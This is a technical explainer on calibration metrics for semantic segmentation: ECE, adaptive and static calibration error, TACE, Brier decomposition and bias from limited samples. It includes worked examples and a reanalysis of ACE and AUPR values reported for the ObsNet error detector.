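AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 depend only on the order of the confidences, so they do not measure whether a model is right on 80% of the pixels to which it assigns 80% confidence. This matters for a planning system that weighs the drawbacks of braking against the chance of a collision. Adaptive calibration error (ACE) compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. It groups pixels into bins whose edges adapt to the data so that each holds the same number of pixels.

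### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events occur. For a predicted class ŷ with confidence p̂, this means

$$P(y = \hat{y} \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

This top-class condition ignores the probabilities of all the other classes. Class-wise calibration is stricter and applies the same condition to each class k:

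$$P(y = k \mid p_k = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and every } k$$

The strictest condition applies to a pixel's full list of class probabilities. Among all pixels with probabilities of .6 for road, .3 for pavement and .1 for car, 60% must be road, 30% pavement and 10% car. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) defines perfect calibration this way.

A model can meet the top-class condition and fail the class-wise one. Suppose it labels 1,000 pixels "road" and 1,000 "pavement", all with a confidence of .80, and is right on 900 of the road pixels and 700 of the pavement pixels. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, but it is underconfident about road and overconfident about pavement.

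Few pixels share exactly the same confidence, so most metrics group similar confidences into bins. The most common one, expected calibration error (ECE), divides the range from 0 to 1 into B bins of equal width. In each bin it takes the gap between the accuracy and the mean confidence, and it weights the gap by the bin's share of the N pixels:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

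If a bin holds 100 of 1,000 pixels, with a mean confidence of .75 and 60 correct predictions, it adds .10 × |.60 − .75| = .015 to the calibration error.

### Crowded bins and cancelled errors

Neural networks tend to give most of their predictions a confidence close to 1. Nixon et al. (2019) point out in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* that this is why one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically determine most of the ECE. If 95% of pixels have a confidence above .90, the top one of ten bins has 95% of the weight. That bin groups confidences of .91 and .999 together, although a calibrated model would be wrong on about one pixel in 11 at .91 and one in 1,000 at .999.

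Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. In an extreme example from Nixon and colleagues, a two-class model makes 450 predictions with a confidence of .52, all incorrect, and 550 with a confidence of .58, all correct. Every prediction falls in the bin from .5 to .6, where the mean confidence is .553 and the accuracy is .550. ECE is therefore .003, although the average gap between confidence and accuracy is .465.

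A milder version could easily occur in the top bin of a segmentation model. Suppose the model is right on 94% of the pixels with a confidence of .92 and on 96% of those with a confidence of .98. If the two groups are the same size, their mean confidence and their accuracy are both .95, so the bin's gap is 0 even though confidence and accuracy differ by .02 in each group.

Equal-count bins put more boundaries where the predictions are crowded. In the extreme example, ten bins of 100 predictions each give an error of .42 because one bin still mixes the two groups. Twenty bins of 50 separate the groups completely and give an error of .465.

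### ACE, SCE and TACE

Nixon and colleagues combined equal-count bins with the class-wise condition. To compute ACE for one class, sort all pixels by the probability that the model gives to that class, whether or not it is the predicted class. Cut the sorted list into R ranges with equal numbers of pixels. In each range, take the absolute gap between the mean probability and the share of pixels that truly belong to the class, and average the gaps over the ranges. ACE is the mean of these values over all K classes:

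$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r,k) - \text{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

Here acc(r, k) is the share of pixels in range r whose true class is k, and conf(r, k) is their mean predicted probability for k.

Six pixels are enough to show the calculation for one class, "car".

| Probability of car | .02 | .04 | .10 | .30 | .80 | .96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a car? | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

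Three ranges of two pixels each have mean car probabilities of .03, .20 and .88, and the shares of pixels that are cars are 0, .5 and 1. The gaps are .03, .30 and .12, so the ACE for this class is their mean, .15.

The same paper introduced static calibration error (SCE), which keeps the classes separate but uses equal-width bins and weights them by size, as ECE does:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{b=1}^{B} n_{bk}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b,k) - \text{conf}(b,k)\bigr|$$

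Here n with the subscript bk is the number of pixels in bin b for class k.

With three equal-width bins, the four lowest pixels share a bin, the middle bin is empty, and SCE for the class is .13.

Thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE) is ACE computed only on probabilities above a small threshold ε, such as .01 or .001. With ε at .05 and two ranges, TACE excludes the first two pixels and is .21 for the class.

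Equal-count binning moves the bin boundaries but still weights every pixel equally, so rare predictions get no extra weight. Each of the R bins holds 1/R of the pixels, which makes the plain average in ACE the same as an average weighted by bin size. Common kinds of pixel therefore still dominate the score.

### What the tests on image classifiers found

Nixon and colleagues tested many variants of calibration error by using them to rank recalibration methods, which correct the probabilities of a trained model. In one test, they varied the number of bins from 10 to 50 in steps of ten for a network trained on CIFAR-10. The rankings were more consistent with equal-count bins. The mean rank correlation between rankings made with different numbers of bins was .59, compared with .37 for equal-width bins. Counting the probabilities of all classes made a slightly larger difference, raising the correlation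 from .36 to .60.

This stability may matter less in segmentation. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, tested recalibration methods on street scenes, aerial photographs and brain scans. ECE changed only marginally as they varied the number of equal-width bins between 20 and 50, and the methods' ranking was stable. An image has so many pixels that even sparsely filled bins often contain a useful number of them, which may explain the difference from CIFAR-10.

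Equal-count bins did worse in another of Nixon and colleagues' tests, which trained ten models on each of three datasets and compared how different metrics ranked the models by calibration. On all three datasets, the rankings were more similar among metrics with equal-width bins than among those with equal-count bins.

| Mean rank correlation between metrics | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
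| Equal-width bins | .58 | .29 | .16 |
| Equal-count bins | .51 | .21 | .12 |

Neither test measures how accurate the metrics are, because nobody knew the models' true calibration errors. A metric can give the same ranking with any number of bins and still be wrong, and several metrics can agree because they share a flaw.

The rankings of eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 help separate the effect of the bins from the effect of counting every class. The table shows the ranks of three of these methods. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one number. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Class-conditional histogram binning replaces the predicted probability of a class with the frequency observed for that class in the same bin.

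| Metric | Bins | Probabilities counted | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Class-conditional histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | equal width | predicted class | 1st | 5th | 6th |
| ECE with equal-count bins | equal count | predicted class | 5th | 2nd | 6th |
| SCE | equal width | all classes | 4th | 8th | 1st |
| ACE | equal count | all classes | 3rd | 8th | 1st |
| TACE, ε = .01 | equal count | all classes, above .01 | 7th | 3rd | 1st |

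SCE and ACE ranked all eight methods in the same order except for one swap between neighbours, so equal-count bins barely affected the ranking when the metric covered every class. They had a larger effect when the metric covered only the predicted class, and temperature scaling dropped from first to fifth. The threshold also changed the ranking, moving isotonic regression from last to third. These rankings come from a single network, so other models could give a different pattern.

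Results on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, support separating the classes. Ordinary histogram binning, which ignores class, cut ECE from .067 to .015, but a class-by-class version of ECE fell only from .224 to .181. Class-conditional histogram binning raised ECE to .083 but lowered the class-by-class version to .156. Part of this is circular, because each method does best on the metric that measures almost exactly what the method corrects. Nixon and colleagues raise this objection to judging histogram binning by ECE, and it applies equally where the class-conditional version ranks first in the table.

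### How a rare class disappears

ACE can be close to 0 even when a model's probabilities for one class are badly wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000,000 pixels. The model gives "pedestrian" a probability of .90 on 10,000 of them, half of which are pedestrians, and 0 on the other 990,000, none of which are. Its probability for the 10,000 pixels is too high by .40.

With 15 equal-count ranges, each range holds about 66,667 pixels. The top range contains the 10,000 reported pixels and 56,667 zeros. Its mean probability is 9,000/66,667 = .135 and its share of pedestrians is 5,000/66,667 = .075, so the gap is .06. The other 14 ranges contain only zeros and have no gap. ACE for the class is .06/15, or .004.

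Using more ranges doesn't help. With 100 ranges, the top one contains exactly the 10,000 reported pixels and has a gap of .40, but averaging it with 99 gaps of 0 again gives .004. SCE is also .004, because the bin with the reported pixels has 1% of the weight. In each case, 990,000 easy, correct predictions of zero dilute the error.

A threshold of .01 removes the zeros, and every remaining pixel has a probability of .90. If right and wrong pixels are mixed at random among the ranges, about half of the pixels in each range are pedestrians, and TACE is .40. But all 10,000 scores are tied, so the range each pixel falls in depends on the sorting program. If the program kept the pixels in image order, some ranges might contain only pedestrians, with a gap of .10, and others none, with a gap of .90. If every range were all right or all wrong, TACE would be .50.

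TACE has a weakness too, because it excludes pixels below its threshold. If another 5,000 pedestrian pixels were scattered among those with a predicted probability of 0, TACE would stay at .40, while ACE would double to about .008. TACE therefore suits checking whether reported pedestrians can be trusted, but not detecting pedestrians that the model confidently rules out.

Nixon and colleagues saw both problems during training. Without a threshold, the ranges on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, lay almost entirely among tiny probabilities. With a threshold, the lowest range on the MNIST training set often started above .99, because the network had fitted nearly every example. They also warn that equal-count ranges can become too wide where predictions are sparse, as in the pedestrian example, whose top range runs from 0 to .90.

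Segmentation papers deal with the imbalance in other ways. *DA-Cal* (2026) computes ECE for each class and averages the results. This gives small and large classes equal weight, but it solves the dilution only if each class's ECE also excludes the many pixels where that class is implausible. *CARD* (Dai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on heart, prostate and brain scans, evaluates only the true organ or lesion and a margin around it made with a 10-pixel kernel. This keeps the difficult borders and discards most of the easy background, but it also discards any confident false alarm far from the true region.

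Kirscher and colleagues also report boundary-aware ECE, which evaluates calibration at different distances from the true outlines. A single uncorrected model on Cityscapes had an ECE of .063 and a boundary-aware ECE of .182, so its confidences were much less reliable near object edges than overall.

### A ceiling of 2/K

ACE also has a low maximum when there are many classes. Let y be 1 if pixel i belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and let p be the model's probability for that class. A range holds N/R pixels, so the value for class k can be written as

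$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\text{acc}(r,k)-\text{conf}(r,k)\bigr| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in r}(y_{ik}-p_{ik})\Bigr| \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_{ik}+p_{ik})$$

The last step uses the triangle inequality. The right-hand side is the class's true share of the pixels plus its mean predicted probability. For the pedestrians, this is .005 + .009 = .014, so the class's ACE cannot exceed .014 with these totals.

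Averaging over the classes gives the ceiling for the whole metric. At each pixel the labels add up to 1 over the classes, and so do the probabilities, so

$$\text{ACE} \le \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(y_{ik}+p_{ik}) = \frac{1}{KN}\cdot 2N = \frac{2}{K}$$

The same argument works for SCE. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, used it to show that a related error, which sums over the classes without dividing by K, cannot exceed 2. An earlier paper had given an upper limit of K.

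With the 19 usual street-scene classes, ACE is at most .105, even for a model that is always wrong and always fully confident, which has an ECE of 1. With 150 classes, the maximum ACE is .013. An ACE of .01 could therefore mean excellent calibration with two classes but very poor calibration with 150.

Dai and colleagues' results show the effect on real scans. Their heart model has four classes, including background, and their prostate model has two. The table gives the errors of uncorrected models on scans from outside the training datasets.

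| Scans | Classes | ECE | SCE | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart, Siemens scanners | 4 | 16.8% | 8.6% | 7.9% |
| Prostate, other hospitals | 2 | 29.0% | 29.7% | 29.1% |

With four classes, SCE and ACE are about half of ECE, and with two classes all three are nearly equal. This fits a mostly overconfident model, for which SCE and ACE should be about 2/K times ECE, where K is the number of classes. If the model overstates the predicted class's probability by .10, it must understate the others by .10 in total, so with four classes the average gap is .20/4 = .05. Multiplying ACE by K/2 would put datasets with different numbers of classes on the same scale, but a rare class would still have little influence.

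### One abbreviation for several metrics

ACE also stands for average calibration error, which uses equal-width bins and gives every bin the same weight. Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, use this version to measure calibration and as part of the training objective. They chose it because confident predictions dominate ECE, while uncertain ones often lie at tissue boundaries, where they matter most to a doctor. Kirscher and colleagues also use average calibration error, but they average only over non-empty bins.

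Adaptive calibration error gives little weight to confidence ranges that contain few pixels, because those ranges get few bins, whereas average calibration error gives a bin with ten pixels the same weight as one with ten million.

The name and the formula both vary between sources. Some code called "adaptive calibration error" bins only the confidence in the predicted class, which makes it ECE with equal-count bins, and the 2/K ceiling doesn't apply to it. Wang's survey uses the name "Adaptive ECE" for Nixon and colleagues' class-by-class formula. *Calibration of Deep Learning Classification Models in fNIRS* (2024), a paper on brain measurements with infrared light, prints that formula with an extra factor for each range's share of the data. Each range holds 1/R of the data, so the extra factor makes the result R times smaller.

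The pedestrian example shows how much the versions' values can differ. The values below all come from the same predictions for the same class, with 15 bins or ranges.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Adaptive, with the extra factor | .0003 |
| Adaptive, as Nixon and colleagues define it | .004 |
| Average, over all bins, with empty bins counted as 0 | .027 |
| Average, over non-empty bins | .20 |
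| Adaptive with a threshold of .01 (TACE) | .40 |

SCE has a similar problem. Kirsch and Gal report that a widely used implementation pools the probabilities of all classes in each bin before comparing them with the labels, whereas the original paper keeps the classes separate. Pooling lets overconfidence about one class cancel underconfidence about another, so the code can give a lower value than the original formula.

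Average calibration error can also move in the opposite direction from ECE. Kirscher and colleagues found that one recalibration method lowered ECE from .340 to .000 (rounded to three decimals) on BraTS, a set of brain tumour scans, but raised average calibration error from .087 to .166. The background fills most of each scan, so correcting it can bring ECE close to 0 even as calibration worsens for the sparse, uncertain voxels around a tumour.

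The two teams disagree about whether a single scan is enough to measure average calibration error. Barfoot and colleagues compute it for each image, arguing that an image has enough voxels for a stable estimate. Kirscher and colleagues pool all test scans because some bins in one scan may hold very few voxels. Even a scan with millions of voxels can have only a handful with a probability near .50, and equal weighting counts their bin as much as any other. Pooling is therefore safer for comparing methods.

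### Bias from a limited sample

Even a perfectly calibrated model usually gets a calibration error above 0. Its accuracy in a bin differs a little from its mean confidence by chance, and taking absolute values prevents the positive and negative differences from averaging out. For a calibrated bin with n independent predictions and accuracy a, the expected gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,a(1-a)}{\pi n}}$$

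If each prediction independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the measured accuracy of a bin with 100 predictions differs from 0.9 by an average of 0.024. When 1,000,000 pixels are split equally into 15 bins, each bin has about 66,667 predictions and the average difference is 0.0009.

The figure for 66,667 predictions understates the expected gap for an image, because neighbouring pixels are not independent. With the groups of 2,500 pixels and the correlation of .5 used earlier, 66,667 pixels would provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. The expected gap would then be about .03, as large as many calibration errors in published tables. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) found that treating pixels as independent was too strong an assumption and would give incorrect guarantees.

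Binning can also make the measured calibration error too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but leaves fewer predictions in each bin, which increases the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance. The best number of bins therefore rises with the amount of data.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the net bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, which gave them artificial models with realistic confidences and a known true calibration error. They drew samples from these models and compared the estimated calibration errors with the true ones.

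Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned metric tested. The advantage was largest for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, where confidences cluster near 1, and smaller for ImageNet, where they are more spread out. This is stronger evidence for equal-count bins than Nixon and colleagues' tests, because the true calibration error was known. The comparison covered only the confidence in the predicted class, so it supports ACE's equal-count bins but does not test its averaging over classes.

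The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which makes it hard to compare two well-calibrated models or to tell how much error remains after recalibration. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 samples, and with fewer than 500 samples only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. *DA-Cal* samples 10,000 pixels per image to save computing time. This is enough if the test set has hundreds of varied images, but not if it has only a few.

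Roelofs and colleagues recommend two corrections, both with equal-count bins. The debiased estimator calculates the gap expected by chance in each bin and subtracts it. The sweep estimator increases the number of bins as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence from bin to bin, on the reasoning that a fall is probably noise. The sweep had about 30% less bias for realistic models, while the debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated ones. When used to select a recalibration method for each of ten classifiers, the sweep led to the same choice as the fitted curves in seven cases, compared with three for standard ECE.

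The debiased estimator subtracts too little if it treats dependent pixels as independent. The sweep can stop early if one badly segmented object lowers the accuracy of a high-confidence bin. Resampling whole images shows how much an estimate varies but does not remove the bias.

More classes make the problem worse for metrics that test the whole list of probabilities. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* (2019) found that the bias of binned ECE for full lists grew with the number of classes, and that estimates were high even for calibrated models. *PAC-Bayes Analysis for Recalibration in Classification* (2024) derived an upper bound on the bias that is much larger for the full list than for the predicted class, because the bins have to divide a space with as many dimensions as there are classes. Class-wise metrics such as ACE avoid this by binning one probability at a time. However,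 a model can pass the class-wise test without being calibrated on the full list, and *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) proves that most common calibration errors can be 0 for a model that is far from calibrated.

### Measures without bins

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov calibration error sorts the pixels by confidence and, starting from the lowest, keeps a running total of the differences between confidence and correctness, divided by the number of pixels. The metric is the largest absolute value this total reaches. In the example where ECE was .003, the total reaches .234 after the 450 wrong predictions and then falls back to .003, so the metric is .234 and detects the errors that cancel out in ECE. It needs no bins and only one sort, which is practical for millions of pixels. It doesn't help with rare classes, since the pedestrian example still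 gives .004.

Kernel density estimation replaces the bins with smooth weights, so that nearby confidences count more than distant ones. The version that Roelofs and colleagues tested had the least bias for perfectly calibrated models but by far the most for realistic ones. They attribute this to the rule for choosing the smoothing width, which had worked on artificial data with a different distribution of confidences. Segmentation confidences, like those of the realistic models, are usually crowded near 1, so anyone using this method on pixels should first test the width on simulated data with a known calibration error.

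Kernel calibration error uses each pixel's full list of probabilities and compares pairs of pixels to check whether those with similar probabilities also have similar errors. *Calibration tests in multi-class classification* found that the number of classes did not affect this metric the way it affects binned ECE, although some estimates behaved oddly with 100 or 1,000 classes. A two-million-pixel image has about two trillion pairs, so comparing them all is impractical. Sampling a few pixels from each of many images would be manageable and would reduce the dependence between neighbours. The result is most useful for testing whether a model is calibrated at all, because its size is hard to translate into a gap in probability.

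The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the 0-or-1 labels. It needs no sorting and adds up image by image, so it is the easiest of these measures to compute on a large test set. It also rewards accuracy, so a lower score does not prove better calibration. For the pedestrian class it is .0041, and it would be .0025 if the model gave the 10,000 pixels the correct probability of .50. The difference of .0016 is the squared gap between the predicted and correct probabilities, .16, multiplied by the 1% of pixels affected.

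That subtraction makes the Brier score useful for pixels. If a correction applies a strictly increasing function to one class's probabilities, it preserves the pixels' order and ties, so any change in the class's Brier score comes entirely from calibration. The 99% of pixels where the class is absent still dilute this change, so it is easier to interpret when divided by the share of pixels that the correction affects.

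## What calibration error adds to the ranking metrics

A score can rank pixels well but be wrong as a probability, or the reverse. The Brier score splits into two terms, one for each failure.

### Calibration and refinement

Let s be a detector's stated probability that a pixel's predicted class is wrong, and let e be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct pixel. Group the pixels by stated probability. If the group with probability s has n pixels, of which a share o are errors, then

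$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-e_i)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_s n_s\,(s-o_s)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_s n_s\,o_s(1-o_s)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is 0 if the share of errors in every group exactly matches the stated share. The refinement term is 0 if every group consists only of errors or only of correct pixels. Lower values are better for both terms. The table applies the formula to four detectors on the same 1,000 pixels, 100 of which are errors.

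| Stated probability of error | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 for every pixel | 0 | .090 | .090 | .50 |
| .40 for errors, .30 for correct pixels | .117 | 0 | .117 | 1.00 |
| .40 for 200 pixels (80 errors), .025 for 800 (20 errors) | 0 | .068 | .068 | .83 |
| The same two groups at .20 and .0125 | .008 | .068 | .076 | .83 |

The first detector assigns every pixel the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at finding errors. The second ranks pixels perfectly but has a worse Brier score than the first, because it gives correct pixels a 30% chance of being wrong. Someone with labelled data could fix the second detector by mapping .40 to 1 and .30 to 0. Remapping scores can't fix the first, because all its pixels have the same score.

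Refinement and AUROC are related but not the same. If the second detector gave .30 to the errors and .40 to the correct pixels, its groups would still be pure and its refinement term still 0, but its AUROC would be 0. The split is also harder to apply to real images, where nearly every pixel has its own score and would form its own group. Binning the scores avoids this, but the two terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score.

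A calibration method can discard useful differences in confidence between predictions. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* gives the example of a medical classifier that is right on 70% of its "malignant" predictions and 80% of its "benign" ones. Giving every "malignant" prediction a confidence of .70 and every "benign" one a confidence of .80 makes the classifier calibrated. But if it predicts both classes equally often, its AUROC for finding its own errors is then only .57, no matter how well the original confidences separated errors from correct predictions.

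### Why temperature scaling can reorder pixels

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a number T, usually fitted on held-out images. In terms of the original probabilities, the new confidence is

$$\frac{p_{\max}^{1/T}}{\sum_{k} p_k^{1/T}}$$

Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted class at any pixel, so the set of errors stays the same. It can change how the pixels rank by confidence, because each pixel's scaled confidence depends on the probabilities of all the classes. For example, suppose one pixel has probabilities .63, .185 and .185, and another has .5, .5 and practically 0. At T = 2, the first pixel's confidence falls from .63 to .48 while the second's stays at .50, so the first pixel now ranks below the second.

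The temperature determines how much the classes with smaller logits affect the order of the pixels. At very low temperatures, the order depends on the gap between the two largest logits, and at very high temperatures it depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average of all the logits. With two classes, these gaps always give the same order, so temperature scaling cannot reorder pixels.

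Temperature scaling can also break the ties that 32-bit rounding creates. At T = 2, top-logit leads of 18 and 25 shrink to 9 and 12.5, so the confidences differ again.

### Four metrics on the same images

Besnier and colleagues used all four metrics in 2021 to test ObsNet, a network that estimates the probability that each class predicted by a segmentation network is wrong. Its inputs are the image, the segmentation network's output and some of that network's internal features. Segmentation networks make few mistakes on their training images, so ObsNet would have few errors to learn from. Besnier and colleagues therefore created more errors by making small adversarial changes to the pixels inside a random shape so that the segmentation network would fail there.

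The segmentation network, Bayesian SegNet, was already an old design at the time, so the results are now mainly useful for showing how the metrics relate. One test set was CamVid, a small dataset of street scenes, with one animal pasted into each of the 233 test images.

| Method | FPR95 | AUPR | AUROC | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 65.4% | 94.9% | 83.2% | .510 |
| Softmax confidence with temperature scaling | 63.8% | 94.9% | 83.7% | .356 |
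| Monte Carlo dropout | 49.3% | 97.3% | 90.1% | .463 |
| ObsNet without attacks in training | 54.2% | 97.1% | 89.1% | .396 |
| ObsNet with attacks in training | 44.6% | 97.6% | 90.9% | .446 |

Temperature scaling has the best ACE in the table, but it hardly improves the ranking. Training ObsNet with attacks improves all three ranking metrics and makes ACE worse.

Temperature scaling had a similar effect on the other test sets, StreetHazards (synthetic street scenes with unusual objects) and BDD Anomaly (real driving scenes in which motorcycles and trains are the unknown objects).

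| Test images | ACE before and after | AUROC before and after | FPR95 before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamVid with animals | .510, .356 | 83.2%, 83.7% | 65.4%, 63.8% |
| CamVid without animals | .480, .302 | 84.4%, 84.6% | 61.9%, 61.9% |
| StreetHazards | .463, .323 | 80.8%, 81.6% | 65.5%, 65.3% |
| BDD Anomaly | .633, .287 | 80.1%, 81.9% | 63.5%, 61.8% |

ACE fell by 30% to 55%, while AUROC rose by less than two points. Any reordering therefore improved AUROC only slightly.

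Changes to a detector can improve ranking while worsening calibration, or worsen both. Besnier and colleagues tried ten kinds of attack on the CamVid images with animals. ACE was between .428 and .464 for the six attacks that brought FPR95 below 50%, and between .374 and .410 for the other four and for ObsNet without attacks. But when they removed parts of ObsNet, both ranking and calibration got worse. Removing its connections to the segmentation network's internal features raised FPR95 from 54.2% to 81.3% and ACE from .396 to .551.

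Which method did better on StreetHazards also depended on the ranking metric. Test-time augmentation, which here took the entropy of predictions over 25 altered copies of each image, beat softmax confidence on AUPR (97.1% against 94.7%) and AUROC (82.7% against 80.8%). But its FPR95 was worse (69.9% against 65.5%), so the two ROC curves must cross.

### Reconstructing the ACE and AUPR values

The ACE values for ObsNet and the methods compared with it cannot come from Nixon and colleagues' class-by-class formula. That formula has a maximum of 2/K, where K is the number of classes. The test command in the released code sets 12 classes for CamVid, which makes the maximum .167, but every ACE on CamVid is at least .302. The values on the other two datasets also exceed their limits.

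The versions that use only one confidence per pixel don't have this limit. TorchUncertainty's AdaptiveCalibrationError computes equal-count ECE, and the ACE class in netcal, a calibration library, computes average calibration error.

The results are also hard to reconcile with equal-count ECE. The segmentation network labels 81.8% of pixels correctly on the CamVid images with animals, so overconfidence can add at most .182 to the calibration error, even if every confidence is 1. An error of .510 would require at least .328 of underconfidence, yet Besnier and colleagues describe modern networks as consistently overconfident. The temperature they fitted should also have removed most of the error on the images without animals, but ACE on those images was still .302. They may have weighted the bins differently or compared the labels with some other quantity.

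Neither their paper nor the README of the released code gives a formula for ACE, but the README lists a separate file for the metrics, Utils/metrics.py. Someone who wants to add a detector to the comparison should compute ACE with that file rather than with another library.

The AUPR values reveal which pixels were positive. In McDermott and colleagues' formula for AUPR, the share of flagged pixels can never exceed 1, so

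$$\text{AUPR} \le 1 - (1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

where π is the prevalence of positives. If the 18.2% of wrong pixels were the positives, the softmax confidence, with its AUROC of 83.2%, could have an AUPR of at most 86.3%. The reported 94.9% is higher, so the correct pixels must be the positives. The chance level is then about 82%, and the difference between 94.9% for softmax and 97.6% for ObsNet lies near the top of a narrow range.

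The same approach shows that the negatives include ordinary errors as well as unknown objects. On BDD Anomaly, an autoencoder that does little better than guessing (AUROC 53.1%) has an AUPR of 88.0%, close to the network's accuracy of 87.0%. If only the motorcycles and trains were negatives, about 99% of pixels would be positives, based on the shares Chan and colleagues list for a version of this dataset, and AUPR could not fall below 95% by Boyd and colleagues' formula. Besnier and colleagues present the results as OOD detection, but the test is misclassification detection on images that contain unknown objects, so a detector can get much of its score by flagging the edges of cars and buildings.

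The released code also includes results in the SegmentMeIfYouCan format, where anomalous pixels are the positives. ObsNet has an AUPR of 75.4% there, against 28.0% for the softmax confidence, a gap of 47 points compared with less than three on CamVid.

ObsNet's FPR95 of 44.6% still has two possible meanings, and the other metrics don't show which is right. If correct pixels are the positives, ObsNet misses 44.6% of the errors when it accepts 95% of the correct pixels. If errors are the positives, as the phrase "detected errors" in the paper suggests, ObsNet flags 44.6% of the correct pixels when it catches 95% of the errors.

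### Unknown objects have no correct class

For an unknown object, the chance that the predicted class is correct is 0. A softmax over 19 classes cannot give a confidence that low, because its largest probability is always at least 1/19, or about 0.053.

Unknown objects therefore make calibration depend on the test set. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the familiar pixels to which it gives a confidence of .90. Accuracy at that confidence falls to 89.7% if unknown objects make up 0.3% of the pixels there, and to 77.4% if they make up 14%. The calibration error at that confidence rises from .003 to .126 without any change to the model.

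A low calibration error is weak evidence that a model handles unknown objects well. On images where 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, a model could give all of those pixels a confidence of 1 and add only about 0.003 to its expected calibration error. *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) includes a reliability diagram, a plot of accuracy against confidence, for the segmentation model underneath its detector. The diagram gives some evidence that the model's confidences contain useful information, but it does not test whether the detector's scores are calibrated.

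An unknown object's missing class is not a problem if the probability describes an event other than class membership. *Fool Me Once* (2021), a paper on rejecting unreliable parts of a segmentation, distinguishes predicting the likelihood of an error from predicting whether a pixel comes from the training distribution. Both events have a yes-or-no answer for every pixel, including those of unknown objects. ObsNet estimates the probability of an error, so its ideal output on an unknown object is 1.

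The probability that a pixel is OOD still depends on prevalence. Suppose a detector is calibrated on images with 14% anomalous pixels, and 80% of the pixels that it scores .80 are anomalous. On a road where only 0.3% of pixels are anomalous, but pixels of each kind get the same scores as before, the correct probability for those pixels is about 7%:

$$\frac{.80}{.20}\times\frac{.003/.997}{.14/.86} = .074, \qquad \frac{.074}{1+.074} \approx .07$$

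AUROC and FPR95 do not change in this example.

Some anomaly scores are not probabilities, so a poor ACE may mean only that the score was not designed to be one. Besnier and colleagues list an ACE for the autoencoder, whose score is the error in reconstructing the image, and for Monte Carlo dropout, whose score is an entropy. The three-class pixel at the start of the report had a normalised entropy of .76, although its stated chance of being wrong was .33.

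An engineer can turn any score into a probability by fitting a curve to the error rate at each score on labelled images. A strictly increasing curve, such as a rising sigmoid, leaves all three ranking metrics unchanged. Isotonic regression can change them slightly because its steps give some different scores the same probability.

### Calibration in unfamiliar cities and weather

De Jorge and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar images that showed known classes in new places or bad weather, so every evaluated pixel had a correct class. They trained a range of convolutional and transformer models on Cityscapes and divided each model's errors by the lowest one on Cityscapes. From Cityscapes to the bad-weather images, the segmentation error (100% minus mean IoU) roughly doubled for recent models and tripled for older ones, while ECE grew about 40-fold for all models.

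This finding does not depend on the choice of bins. De Jorge and colleagues reached similar conclusions with equal-width bins, equal-count bins and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov error.

Fitting a temperature on Cityscapes worked well for other Cityscapes images but brought little relative improvement in the new conditions. The team then tried two methods that adapt the temperature to the image.

The first sorts the calibration images into 16 clusters by their features and fits a temperature for each. A new image gets the temperature of the nearest cluster. This helped calibration much more when the calibration set included images from the new conditions. De Jorge and colleagues proved that lowering ECE within each cluster does not always lower it overall. Suppose two equal clusters both have a confidence of .80 but accuracies of .70 and .90. Their errors cancel, so the combined ECE is 0. Lowering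 the first cluster's confidence to .75 halves its own error but raises the combined ECE to at least .025.

The second method, local temperature scaling, trains a small network to predict each pixel's temperature from the image and the logits. Even when trained only on Cityscapes, it clearly improved calibration in bad weather. For some models, it improved calibration there more than a single temperature fitted on bad-weather images did.

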